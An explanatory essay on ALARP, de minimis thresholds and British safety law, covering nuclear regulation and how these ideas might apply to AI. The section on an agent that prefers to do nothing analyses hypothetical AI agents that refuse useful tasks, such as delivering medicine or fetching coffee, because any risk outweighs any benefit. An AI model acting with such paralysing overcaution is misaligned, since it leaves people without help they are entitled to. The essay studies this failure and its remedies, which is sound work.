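# ALARP and Negligible-Risk Thresholds as Alternatives to Zero Risk, and What They Offer for AI

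## Why zero risk is hard to require, and what replaced it

ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", is a principle from British safety law that requires whoever creates a risk to keep reducing it until the next measure would cost too much for the safety it adds. British inspectors apply it to everything from farms to nuclear power stations. Under a de minimis rule, the regulator sets a level of risk it considers negligible and does not regulate anything below it. Both are alternatives to a zero-risk requirement, which forbids an activity or substance if it carries any risk of a given harm. Some researchers now want to apply these rules to artificial intelligence, where developers cannot promise zero harm either.

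### Individual and societal risk

In this field, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes risk from a hazard, which is anything that can cause harm. In HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, water on a staircase is a hazard, and the risk is the likelihood that someone slips on it, together with how badly the fall hurts them.

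Neither the probability of a harm nor its severity is usually enough on its own to judge a risk. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), a paper on the harm that autonomous systems may still cause after developers add safeguards, argues that a fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if its effects are contained and easy to repair, but that a low probability does not make an irreversible catastrophe acceptable.

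Individual risk is the yearly probability that a given activity kills one exposed person. Regulators often state it as a figure like one in a million per year, which is hard to picture. The Open University suggests thinking of 30 seconds in a year, but a head count probably helps more. If everyone in a country of 60 million people runs this risk, about 60 of them will die of it each year. In a town of 20,000, it means one death every fifty years on average. Over seventy years, a person's risk adds up to about one in 14,000.

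For comparison, HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) puts the British risk of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home at about one in a million per year, and the risk from lightning at one in ten million. High-risk groups of workers in industries such as mining faced a risk of about one in 1,000. A man of 40 had roughly one chance in 600 of dying within the year from any cause. These are averages, and an individual's risk may be higher or lower.

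Societal risk concerns accidents that harm many people at once, and regulators state it as how often a given number of deaths may occur. Measures of individual risk don't capture it. The imaginary chemical plant in HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* has about one chance in 100,000 each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people, which gives 0.0002 expected deaths a year. Two hundred people who each run a separate one-in-a-million annual risk have the same expected number of deaths, but those deaths would come singly and years apart. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) gives a reason for treating the explosion as worse. People are more averse to hazards that can kill many at once, and such a disaster damages public trust in the regulator and the government as well as in the company, however unlikely it seemed beforehand.

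### What a rule of zero would demand

Zero risk is appealing partly because people object to imposed risks much smaller than the ones they choose to take. In 2001, HSE described a growing expectation of a society free of involuntary risk. A zero-risk rule would also avoid the argument about how much risk is too much.

Some British safety regulations impose absolute duties, but the general duties apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP), which HSE treats as equivalent to ALARP. HSE explains that absolute safety cannot be guaranteed, so without this kind of qualification the law would impose duties that nobody could fulfil. It also tells new inspectors that even when a risk is ALARP, the harm will sometimes happen, and that only stopping the activity removes the risk entirely.

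Stopping an activity removes its risk, but other risks take its place. A person who stays at home may die in a house fire. A country that refuses a nuclear power station because of its risk must get the electricity elsewhere or do without. Dams are one alternative, and the worst post-war accident in Western Europe that HSE could name in its nuclear document was the overtopping of a dam in northern Italy in 1963, which killed more than 2,000 people. A regulator who applied a zero-risk rule only to reactors would miss the dam's risk. This doesn't prove that the reactor is the better choice, only that every option carries some risk.

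Scientific progress makes the difficulty worse. Governments first regulated obvious hazards, such as the dust that gave miners silicosis and the unguarded machinery that maimed factory workers. As regulators dealt with those, HSE observes, less visible hazards drew more attention, often with risks that scientists could barely define. Under a zero-risk rule, every such discovery requires a ban. Suppose a chemist who can detect a contaminant at one part in a million finds none, and the product stays on sale. If a better instrument then finds it at one part in a billion, the law forbids the product even though it is no more dangerous than before. The Delaney clause, a 1958 US ban on food additives found to cause cancer, created this problem.

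### When harm falls with dose but never reaches zero

Some hazards have a safe level. Radiation, for example, damages skin only above a certain dose, so a limit set comfortably below that dose prevents the injury. A regulator can therefore require zero risk of that particular harm, and the requirement can be met.

Cancer is different, at least under the assumption that most radiation regulators use. The linear no-threshold model (LNT) treats the added probability of cancer as proportional to the dose:

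added risk = slope × dose

The added cancer risk from radiation is proportional to the dose, however small the dose, so only zero exposure brings zero added risk. A rule that forbade any such risk would therefore forbid all exposure, which would rule out medical X-rays and nuclear power.

The evidence for the straight line is strong at high doses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors and radioactive materials, reviewed it in a 2026 proposed rule. Among survivors of the atomic bombs, cancer risk rises in proportion to dose down to about 100 milligray, roughly twice what the United States allows a nuclear worker in a year. Below that, the data are less clear. David Brenner, who directs a radiological research centre at Columbia University, described the problem in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety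 rule* (2026) as looking for a very small increase over a very large background.

About 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers, so a group of 100,000 people will have about 20,000 such deaths without any extra radiation. Chance alone would typically shift that total by around 126 in either direction, so nobody could detect 20 additional deaths caused by an exposure.

The lower end of the line is therefore an extrapolation, which the NRC adopted as policy in 1991 because it had no convincing evidence of a threshold. Critics have asked the agency to abandon the model, some arguing that low doses are beneficial. The NRC refused in 2021, citing a lack of compelling evidence. In its 2026 proposal, the agency was more sympathetic. It said it was overly simplistic to conclude that even the lowest dose raises cancer risk, since cells repair damage and the margins of error at very low doses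 include no effect at all. But it found no better model ready for use, and it cited a 2020 analysis that put any threshold at no more than 1 rem (the American unit of radiation dose). Workers are allowed up to 5 rem a year, so even if a threshold exists, the permitted range includes doses that probably carry some risk.

### An agent that prefers to do nothing

The same problem arises in the design of AI agents. Suppose that designers instruct an agent to minimise the probability of harm first, and to consider usefulness only when options tie on that measure. The agent can deliver a medicine, with a one-in-a-billion chance of injuring someone on the way, or it can stay where it is, which the designers have scored as harmless. It will stay where it is, however valuable the medicine is, because staying has the lower probability of harm.

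Decision theorists call this a lexicographic ordering, because dictionaries sort words by their first letter before their second. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) derives such orderings from axioms with AI safety in mind, and shows that even an infinitesimal gain on the first priority outranks a large gain on the second. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the example of a robot that takes "do not kill" literally and ranks it above every request. The robot may refuse to drive out for a coffee, since any car journey might kill someone. Giving harm a very large but finite weight avoids this. If an injury counts as a million times worse than the delivery is good, a one-in-a-billion chance of injury reduces the delivery's expected value by only a thousandth, so the robot still makes the trip.

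The agent's paralysis depends largely on its designers having assigned inaction a zero probability of harm. A patient who gets no medicine may come to harm, and if the designers put that probability at one in 1,000, the same agent will deliver the medicine. Scoring inaction more honestly therefore fixes the paralysis in this case, but the agent still ranks any reduction in risk above everything else. Given two routes to the patient, it would choose the one that is safer by one part in a trillion, whatever it had to give up to do so. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a robot that comes to a standstill for a different reason. Each time it replans, a small penalty for committing makes "do nothing" score slightly better than either of two nearly equal options. The paper adds that prolonged inaction can allow harm through delay.

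*Absolutist AI* (2023) tries to keep the strict priority of duties over usefulness without paralysing the agent. The agent calculates the expected violation of its duties for each act, rounds it to the nearest multiple of some number *n*, and chooses between tied acts by their usefulness. If *n* is one in a million, a one-in-a-billion chance of a violation rounds to zero, so the agent sends out the medicine. The results depend heavily on the choice of *n*, which the context is supposed to determine. A regulator who wants to ignore small risks has to make the same choice.

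### A limit, a duty and a cutoff

Regulators who gave up on zero replaced it with some mixture of three rules.

An upper limit, or tolerability limit, is the level above which a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional circumstances. The American limit of 5 rem a year on workers' radiation doses serves a similar purpose, and an inspector can check compliance by measurement. But a limit alone gives a company just below it no reason to reduce risk further.

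Under ALARP, or its counterpart in radiation protection, ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), a company whose risk is already below the limit must still look for ways to reduce it and adopt those that are worth their cost. British law favours safety in this comparison, because a company may refuse a measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This flexibility makes it unclear when a company has done enough, and HSE concedes that no simple formula exists.

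A de minimis cutoff provides the stopping point. The name comes from a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Most people treat lightning in a similar way, taking a few simple precautions and otherwise ignoring the chance that it will kill them. The idea still has supporters in radiation protection, and the American Nuclear Society's *INL makes a case for eliminating ALARA and setting higher dose limits* reports a call for the United States to set its own de minimis threshold.

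British practice combines a limit with a duty, and sorts risks into three bands. The lowest band, "broadly acceptable", differs from a de minimis cutoff because the company's legal duty remains, even though the regulator will not normally press it to reduce the risk further. In *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites under Britain's major-accident regulations, HSE still expects such a company to demonstrate that its risks are ALARP. The company can do this by pointing to codes, standards and good practice, provided they are up to date and relevant to the plant. If a cheap new valve becomes standard in the industry, the company therefore has to consider fitting it, whereas it could ignore the valve if the law had declared the same risk de minimis.

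*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) discusses safety cases for the most capable AI models. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity, and therefore the risk, would appear infinite. The paper suggests that ALARP eases this problem, because a developer may deploy once the cost of further risk reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This seems only half right. If preventing the catastrophe is worth infinitely much, no finite cost is disproportionate to it, and ALARP again requires zero risk. The developer can stop reducing risk only after someone has put a finite value on the harm or settled which controls are enough.

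### The value of preventing a fatality

Regulators do put a finite value on the harm of a death. The value of preventing a fatality (VPF), also known as the value of a statistical life, is the amount public bodies assign to many small reductions in risk that together reduce expected deaths by one. According to the philosopher Jonathan Wolff, people need such a value once they accept that a safety measure could be too expensive to be worth having, because they then need some way of saying what "too expensive" means.

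Suppose a measure lowers each of a million people's yearly risk of death by one in a million, so that on average one fewer person dies each year. If each of them would pay £2 for the improvement, the value of preventing a fatality (VPF) is £2 million. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives a current figure for a fatal injury of £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, made up of £1,694,000 for the human loss and £570,000 for financial costs such as lost output. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends using such values more widely for consistency, so that departments do more about some hazards and less about others where the benefits do not justify the cost.

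In HSE's chemical plant example, an explosion would kill 20 people and has a 0.00001 chance of happening each year. Over the plant's 25-year life, that comes to 20 × 0.00001 × 25 = 0.005 expected deaths. HSE uses the 2003 value of £1,336,800 per death prevented, so preventing the expected deaths is worth £6,684, and including injuries brings the total to £9,283. Eliminating the explosion risk would therefore be worth less than £10,000, before the extra weight that British law gives to safety. At the current value, the deaths alone would come to £11,320. These sums are small for an accident that would kill 20 people because the accident is so unlikely.

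The VPF reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks, not the price of a named person's life. Nobody can say whose death the measure at the plant would prevent, and probably nobody would have died without it. Rescuers do not call off the search for a particular miner trapped underground when the cost passes £2 million. Someone who pays £2 to escape a one-in-a-million risk of death would not accept £2 million to be killed. We therefore can't infer much about what people would want in return for a large risk from what they will pay to reduce a small one. Wolff asks whether there is any reason to keep the VPF constant across risks of different sizes, or across different people who face the same risk.

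## The British legal test: Edwards v National Coal Board and later cases

The usual British test, which comes from a 1949 judgment about a miner's death, allows a company to refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The value of preventing a fatality doesn't determine how large that disproportion must be.

### The death at Marine Colliery

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery in South Wales, was walking along an underground road when a large part of its side fell and killed him. The rock had come away along a "glassy slant", a slippery layer that does not bind to the material around it, in this case a fossilised tree. The trial judge found that no inspection could have detected the slant.

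The claim for compensation relied on section 49 of the Coal Mines Act 1911, which required the owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. Under section 102(8), the owner could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid the breach, according to the legal advice organisation CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017).

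The National Coal Board, which ran the newly nationalised mines, argued that nothing had pointed to the defect, and that guarding against such hidden defects would mean propping or lining every road in every mine, including the safe ones. The trial judge agreed. *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law* (Gilles, 2002) reports that the claimant's lawyers argued on appeal that evidence of cost was inadmissible. They said the defence covered unforeseen accidents, and an owner who left walls unsupported to save money could not use it. They added that if the court did consider cost, it must also consider how many miners the supports would protect.

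All three judges in the Court of Appeal found against the Board, but none held that cost was irrelevant. The Board lost because it had offered so little evidence of what the work would cost. The road was only 400 yards long and about half of it already had supports. The Board's officials had never considered whether they could reasonably support the rest.

The judges did not agree on which costs to count. Lord Justice Singleton looked only at the road where Edwards died. Lord Justice Tucker also started there, but he was willing to consider the Board's other obligations. The Board had owned the mines for less than a year, and it could have tried to show that it planned to secure the roads in order of priority and had not yet reached this one. Lord Justice Asquith thought the evidence inadequate whether the court considered one road or all the mines.

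This disagreement matters because timbering every road in the country costs far more than timbering 200 yards of road, but also protects far more people. HSE now expects companies to assess risks across a whole system and then location by location, because a measure that is too expensive to use everywhere may still be reasonable where the risk is unusually high.

### Risk on one scale, sacrifice on the other

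In a passage that British regulators still quote, Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible", so an owner need not take every safety measure that engineers could devise. The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, and may refuse a measure only if there is "a gross disproportion between them".

The risk side includes how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. Asquith was not consistent about this. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council*, a negligence case that reached his court a few months after Edwards, a metal splinter had blinded a mechanic who had only one working eye. Asquith held that the employer owed him no more care than it owed his colleagues, since his disability made an accident no more likely. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously rejected that reasoning in 1950, although the judges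 split three to two on whether the employer should have given the mechanic goggles.

The sacrifice, in "money, time or trouble", goes on the other scale. HSE counts the cost of installing, running and maintaining a measure, and any production lost because of it, then subtracts any savings. It does not consider whether a particular company can afford the measure. The Court of Appeal took the same view in *R v Howe and Son*, a sentencing case reported in 1999, because otherwise workers at small firms would face greater risks than those at large ones.

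Asquith also required the owner to do the weighing before the accident. Once someone has died, almost any precaution that would have saved them looks worthwhile. In *Marshall v Gotham*, a roof fall killed a gypsum miner, and the company afterwards started using hydraulic props near the site. The trial judge held that it should have used them earlier, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Justice Jenkins pointed out that if owners were judged by hindsight, an owner whose engineers had correctly advised that a roof needed no support would still have to support it in case something unforeseeable happened.

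Finally, the employer has to prove the disproportion, and the Coal Board lost on this point. Supporting every road may well have cost too much, but the claimant did not have to show otherwise.

### The 1974 Act and the reversed burden of proof

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 extended the phrase from mines and factories to almost all British workplaces. Section 2 requires employers to ensure their employees' health, safety and welfare so far as is reasonably practicable, and section 3 imposes a similar duty towards other people the business might endanger. The Act does not define "reasonably practicable", so courts and regulators still refer to the earlier cases.

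Edwards was a civil claim, but under the 1974 Act an employer who breaches these duties commits a crime, even if nobody is hurt. Since 2009, courts have been able to imprison convicted individuals for up to two years. Section 40 nevertheless puts the burden of proof on the accused, as Asquith did in Edwards. They must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than they did. In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that this was compatible with the presumption of innocence, partly because employers are well placed to know what they did to avoid the risk.

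*R v Chargot* (2008) concerned what the prosecution still has to prove. Shaun Riley had died on a farm in Lancashire when the dumper truck he was driving overturned. The defendants argued that the prosecution had to identify what they had done wrong. The House of Lords held that the prosecution only had to prove that the employer had failed to ensure safety, which here meant exposing Riley to a material risk. The defendants then had to show that they had done everything reasonably practicable.

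In Chargot, Lord Hope made this rule less harsh by excluding risks that are "trivial or fanciful". He explained that the Act does not aim at an entirely risk-free environment, and that it covers material risks that a reasonable person would recognise and guard against. Prosecutors still need not show that anyone was in actual danger, because the Court of Appeal had already held, in a 1993 case about the Science Museum, that "risk" in section 3 means a possibility of danger.

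Lord Hope's boundary serves partly as a de minimis rule, but he attached no number to it. A one-in-a-million risk is not automatically trivial, because a reasonable person might well guard against it if the possible accident is terrible and the precaution is obvious.

### The European Commission's challenge

While Chargot was going through the courts, the European Commission was arguing that the British wording was too lenient on employers. The 1989 European directive on health and safety at work requires employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work", with no mention of reasonable practicability. It allows member states to limit employers' responsibility only for events such as unforeseeable circumstances beyond the employer's control, or exceptional events whose consequences the employer could not have avoided even with all due care.

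In Case C-127/05, the Commission asked the European Court of Justice to rule that Britain had breached the directive. The Commission argued that an employer was responsible for any harm to its workers' health unless one of those narrow exceptions applied, whatever prevention cost. Under that rule, the Coal Board might have escaped liability because the glassy slant was undetectable, but it could not have relied on the price of timber. The British government replied that the directive imposed a duty to make work safe but did not prescribe what liability should follow an accident.

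The Court dismissed the case in June 2007. It held that the directive did not require liability without fault. The Commission had also argued that the British phrase weakened the duty itself, whatever the form of liability, but the Court found that the Commission had not proved this. The Court therefore did not accept the near-absolute reading, but it did not approve gross disproportion as the right test either. Some other European safety rules set a different standard, and HSE warns its staff that regulations based on them may not follow ALARP.

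### Good practice before calculation

Most employers never make the "computation" that Asquith described. In most cases an inspector compares the employer's precautions with relevant good practice, which HSE defines as standards it has recognised as satisfying the law when applied appropriately. An employer who wants to use other precautions must show that they control the risk at least as well.

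The reasons for starting with good practice are mostly practical. HSE settles it in discussion with employers, unions and specialists, who have already considered the risk and the cost of controlling it. A builder putting up an ordinary scaffold can therefore adopt the accepted precautions without estimating the probability of a fall. But the legal duty remains, and the builder has to check that the standard covers all the risks on the site.

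Common practice is not necessarily good practice. In *General Cleaning Contractors v Christmas* (1952), a window cleaner was standing on a sill and holding on to the window when a loose sash closed on his fingers and he fell. The employer pointed out that cleaners usually worked this way. The House of Lords still found the employer negligent, because testing the sash and wedging it open would have been easy. Conversely, HSE tells its inspectors not to enforce a higher standard just because a few companies have adopted it.

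Calculation may be needed when the technology is new or the situation is too complex for existing standards, but even then judgment is often enough. HSE gives two deliberately extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously isn't. For less clear cases in high-hazard industries, a company may convert the costs and safety benefits to money and compare them. It then needs to know roughly how many times larger than the benefits the costs must be to count as grossly disproportionate.

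### Putting a number on "gross"

That number is the disproportion factor, the multiple by which a measure's cost must exceed the value of its safety benefit before a company may refuse it:

largest cost required = disproportion factor × value of the safety benefit

Suppose a measure costs £100,000 and would prevent an expected 0.01 deaths over its lifetime. At the current value of £2,264,000 per death prevented, the benefit is worth £22,640, so the measure costs about 4.4 times its benefit. With a factor of 2, the company must spend up to £45,280 and can refuse the measure, but with a factor of 10 the limit is £226,400 and the company has to pay. HSE applies the same method in its worked example for a chemical plant.

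The commonly quoted range of 2 to 10 comes from evidence HSE gave to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s. HSE suggested a factor of 2 for low risks to the public, up to 3 for risks to workers, and 10 for high risks to the public. It acknowledges that no authoritative case law addresses what the factor should be, and it expects companies to argue for one based on the circumstances of each case.

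The idea that the factor should rise with the risk comes from Tucker, who said in Edwards that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. HSE infers that both the spending and the bias towards safety should increase, but Tucker's remark doesn't clearly require a greater bias. If a risk doubles, the benefit of eliminating it doubles too, so cost already matters less in an ordinary comparison. Multiplying that benefit by a larger factor as well needs a separate justification.

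### The dispute over the word "gross"

Asquith said he was following Lord Atkin in *Coltness Iron v Sharp* (1938), a case about a machine left unguarded for a few minutes during repairs. But Atkin had written only that the trouble and expense of other protection were "so disproportionate" that the defence succeeded. Asquith added "gross", though there was so little evidence of cost in Edwards that the Board would have lost under either wording.

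The House of Lords considered the phrase in *Marshall v Gotham* in 1954. The roof fall had resulted from slickenside, a rare fault that miners could not find by their usual method of tapping the roof with a hammer. The mine had had no such fall for 20 years, and shoring up the whole roof would have made mining there impossible. The company won. Elliott and Appleby, a barrister and a solicitor writing in the magazine *Safety and Health Practitioner*, point out that none of the judges used the words "gross disproportion". Lord Oaksey asked only whether the precautions were "disproportionate to the risk involved".

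They also quote Lord Reid, who said that an employer must take a practicable precaution unless that would be unreasonable in all the circumstances. Reid added that because men's lives may be at stake, courts should not lightly find a practicable precaution unreasonable. This seems to go further than plain proportionality, and Gilles reads him as endorsing Asquith's test. Marshall therefore seems to give both sides some support. It does not repeat "gross", but at least one of its judges gave safety more weight than cost.

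The strongest judicial criticism of the gross disproportion test came in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011). Mrs Baker had worked in a noisy clothing factory from 1971 to 1989 and lost some of her hearing. The Supreme Court ruled for the employers by three to two. Lord Mance, in the majority, called the test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", because the statute only required employers to do what was reasonably practicable. The two dissenting judges referred to the test without rejecting it.

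How much his remark changed the law is unclear. The main dispute in Baker was about how far employers could rely on a 1972 government code of practice on noise, and the majority held that an ordinary employer could do so until the late 1980s. Lord Mance also gave the criticism as his own opinion, introducing it with "in my view". *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) attributes the criticism to the whole Court when reporting a government taskforce's proposal to replace the test with plain proportionality. HSE kept the test after Baker, and its guide for new staff still included it when HSE updated the page in 2023.

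### A bias towards safety, or plain proportionality

HSE's best argument for a bias towards safety is that risk estimates are often wrong. If the measure in the example would prevent 0.1 deaths rather than 0.01, its benefit would be £226,400, and a company that had rejected it by simply comparing cost with estimated benefit would have made a bad decision. Underestimating a risk is worse than overestimating it, because it can lead to deaths rather than wasted money. The argument is weaker when the risk estimate is already pessimistic, because the disproportion factor then allows for the same uncertainty twice.

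The bias also gives some protection against the employer's self-interest. The employer usually estimates both the cost and the risk, and saves money if the measure looks too expensive. With a factor of 1, a modest exaggeration of the cost could justify refusing the measure.

Elliott and Appleby think the bias has no basis in law or logic. They warn that it may force companies to spend irrationally and that it is a particular problem for public bodies. The National Health Service has a fixed budget, so money it spends on a safety measure with small benefits cannot go to treatment that might save more lives. Elliott and Appleby would let such bodies set the threshold according to their budgets, despite the ruling in Howe that financial strength does not change the standard of care.

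They also argue that a criminal conviction should require a worse failure than a claim for compensation does, so the amount an employer must spend to avoid conviction should be lower. They suggest a civil threshold of £1.5 million per death prevented, which was the Department for Transport's value at the time, and a criminal threshold of about £0.5 million, in effect a disproportion factor of one third.

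A prosecutor could reply that section 40 already settles who bears the uncertainty about cost.

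## British nuclear power: setting and revising tolerable risk

The Sizewell B inquiry, where HSE suggested disproportion factors of 2 to 10, also led to the three bands of risk that British regulators use today. The inquiry examined a plan to build a pressurised water reactor on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, the barrister who led it, recommended in his 1987 report that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk workers and the public should have to tolerate from nuclear power stations.

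HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992. In 2001, *Reducing risks, protecting people* extended the framework to other industries. According to *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), the ALARP duty comes from the 1974 Act, but the bands are only the regulators' policy. The government can therefore ask for different boundaries without amending the Act.

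HSE used "tolerable" to mean that people are willing to live with a risk for some benefit, provided somebody is controlling it properly. They may still dislike the risk and want it reduced.

### The figures for workers and the public

The framework has two boundaries, which HSE stated as a person's yearly risk of death:

| Boundary | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
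| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Between the two boundaries, a risk is tolerable only if the company has made it ALARP.

HSE based the workers' limit on what people already put up with. One in 1,000 was about the risk in the most dangerous ordinary occupations, such as parts of mining, and HSE judged that no large group of workers should face more than that for much of their working lives. It set the public's limit ten times lower, at one in 10,000, because other people impose the risk on the public for the wider good of society. That limit was also close to the average risk of dying on British roads in the 1980s. For new nuclear power stations, HSE proposed a stricter benchmark of one in 100,000.

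The lower boundary is based on a comparison with everyday risks. A person's chance of dying in any given year, averaged over a lifetime, is about one in 100, so adding one in a million makes almost no difference. People also accept risks of about that size when they use gas and electricity at home.

These arguments for the upper limits are fairly weak. Miners worked with a one in 1,000 risk, but this doesn't show that they thought it reasonable, since some may have had no better job available. However, most industries were already much safer than the limits required, so the duty to reduce risk further usually mattered more than exactly where the limits were set.

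### Basic Safety Levels and Objectives

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which grew out of a division of HSE, turned the bands into numbers that its inspectors could use. Its Safety Assessment Principles contain nine numerical targets for normal operation, faults and accidents. Each has a Basic Safety Level (BSL), which marks the top of the tolerable band, and a Basic Safety Objective (BSO), which marks the top of the broadly acceptable band.

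ONR expects a new plant to meet every BSL. Two of them are also legal limits on radiation dose, set at 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year for workers and 1 mSv a year for the public. If an existing plant fails one of the other BSLs, its operator can keep running it only if it shows that no improvement is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a clear plan to reduce the risk. ONR will also consider shutting the plant down.

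ONR thinks that further scrutiny of a plant that already meets a BSO would waste its inspectors' time. The law still requires the operator to make any further improvement that is reasonably practicable, so in principle an operator can meet the BSO and still break the law. An operator may also be justified in stopping before it reaches the BSO if the next measure would cost too much.

The BSO for people outside the site comes from a short calculation. Under the linear no-threshold model (LNT), each sievert of dose adds about 5 percent to a person's risk of dying of cancer. ONR divided the broadly acceptable risk by that figure:

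0.000001 per year ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 mSv per year

The same slope converts other doses into risks:

| Dose | Where it comes from | Added risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 mSv | BSO for a person off the site, per year | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.08 mSv | One transatlantic flight | 1 in 250,000 |
| 1 mSv | Legal limit for the public, per year | 1 in 20,000 |
| 2.7 mSv | Average UK dose from all sources, per year | 1 in 7,400 |
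| 20 mSv | Legal limit for workers, per year | 1 in 1,000 |

Fingleton calls the 0.02 mSv figure overly conservative because the average person in Britain receives more than a hundred times as much each year, nearly all of it from natural and medical sources. In Cornwall, where the ground releases more radon gas, the average is 8.3 mSv a year. Moving there from an average part of the country would add as much dose in one year as 280 years of exposure at the BSO.

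The comparison shows that 0.02 mSv is tiny next to differences in dose that most people ignore, but it doesn't show that the average dose is harmless. If the model is right, 2.7 mSv a year carries a risk of about one in 7,400, which would be above the public's tolerability limit if a factory imposed it. People accept background radiation largely because they can't avoid it, and medical scans because they benefit from them. Still, anyone who considers a risk of one in a million broadly acceptable and trusts the model's slope has to accept 0.02 mSv as the corresponding dose. Critics of the figure have to reject one of those premises or argue that the regulator should stop its scrutiny at a higher level of risk.

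The workers' figures fit the calculation less well. The BSO for employees who work with radiation is 1 mSv a year, which corresponds to a risk of one in 20,000, or fifty times the broadly acceptable risk. ONR must therefore have based it on something else, probably what well-run plants could achieve.

### The ratchet argument

In February 2025, Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, and later chose the economist John Fingleton to lead it. Its final report in November argued that ALARP had come to push operators to keep reducing risk even when the benefit was negligible.

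Part of the problem, according to Fingleton, is how relevant good practice grows. Suppose one company builds a plant with an unusually good filter and describes it in the safety case. Inspectors may then treat the filter as good practice, and the next company installs one because arguing would take longer. A third company then starts from this higher standard, although nobody has discovered a new danger or shown that the filter is worth its price.

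The numerical targets changed in a similar way. ONR's principles set lower dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the harm per unit of dose had hardly changed. Lower doses are some evidence that further reductions have become practicable, which is relevant to ALARP. But the BSO was supposed to mark the level below which doses are broadly acceptable, and a fall in average doses is not evidence that this level has changed.

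Defenders of the BSOs reply that inspectors use them only to decide when to stop. Fingleton answers that companies and inspectors treat them as targets, encouraged by the word "objective" and by ONR's statement that the BSOs reflect modern standards. Companies also worry about their relationship with the regulator, and often expect extra safety work to cost less than a dispute. They therefore choose designs that eliminate the risk of rejection, which may have little to do with the risk of an accident.

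The Adam Smith Institute's *Britain invented nuclear power. Why did it forget how to build it?* blames the regulator's incentives. Officials are held responsible if a design they approve later fails, but not for the delay if they demand another change. The institute, a free-market think tank, wants to scrap ALARP. It says that Hinkley Point C, the nuclear plant under construction in Somerset, needed about 7,000 design changes, and that France and Finland built similar reactors for 27 and 53 percent less.

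This plausibly explains why regulators might ask for too much, but it is a much weaker explanation of the whole difference in cost. Britain did not start building another reactor for 22 years after Sizewell B began operating, and many of its skilled workers meanwhile retired or left the industry. Fingleton also blames overlapping regulators, slow government decisions and near-monopoly suppliers with little reason to cut costs. Nobody in this debate has separated ALARP's share of the extra cost from the rest.

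### The lift limit and the air filters

Fingleton's two main examples come from the assessment of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a design that Hitachi-GE hoped to build in Britain.

The first concerns the reactor's spent fuel pool, which sits on the operating deck, as is normal for this type of reactor. Hitachi-GE argued from experience abroad that the arrangement was ALARP. Some ONR inspectors disagreed, citing the 30-centimetre limit on lifts at Sizewell B as good practice, although Sizewell B has a fundamentally different design. The alternatives included a second lifting system, a major redesign of the building, and a ramp that would have needed a 230-metre-long structure. Fingleton says these were grossly disproportionate, and that some would have increased the risk. ONR accepted the original design after the argument had taken considerable time and money.

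If this account is right, the inspectors chose a poor comparison, and although applying the ALARP test eventually led to the right answer, the delay caused harm. A weaker legal test might have shortened the argument, but so might deciding earlier whether a rule for one kind of reactor was relevant to another.

In the second example, the design did gain extra equipment during the assessment, namely high-efficiency air filters for the exhaust from the radioactive waste building and the fuel-handling area. Fingleton calls the change expensive and puts the benefit at one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If he means the limit for the public, the filters reduce a person's dose by at most 0.0001 mSv a year, which corresponds to a risk of five in a billion.

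If 20,000 people each received that benefit for 60 years, the filters would prevent 20,000 × 60 × 0.000000005 = 0.006 expected deaths. At the current value of preventing a fatality (VPF), this benefit is worth about £13,600, so even with a disproportion factor of 10, the company would not have to spend more than £136,000. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations underlie British radiation law, warns against adding up very small doses in this way because the model is so uncertain at such doses. Still, the filters seem hard to justify on routine emissions alone. Fingleton gives neither their price nor an estimate of what they might catch in an accident, and either could change the result.

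But he also describes how the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months by questioning the earthquake protection proposed for a new building. It did this under the same law and with the regulator's agreement. This suggests that companies can already get proportionate decisions if they are willing to argue for them, though a newcomer to the industry might not want to try.

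All of these cases come from a taskforce set up to speed up nuclear projects, and an inquiry into missed hazards would probably have collected different ones. Starmer asked for radical reforms that would improve delivery without compromising safety, and the taskforce took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. It chose not to publish references for the evidence behind its case studies, partly so that people would speak openly. The cases may well be accurate, but outsiders can't check them or tell how typical they are.

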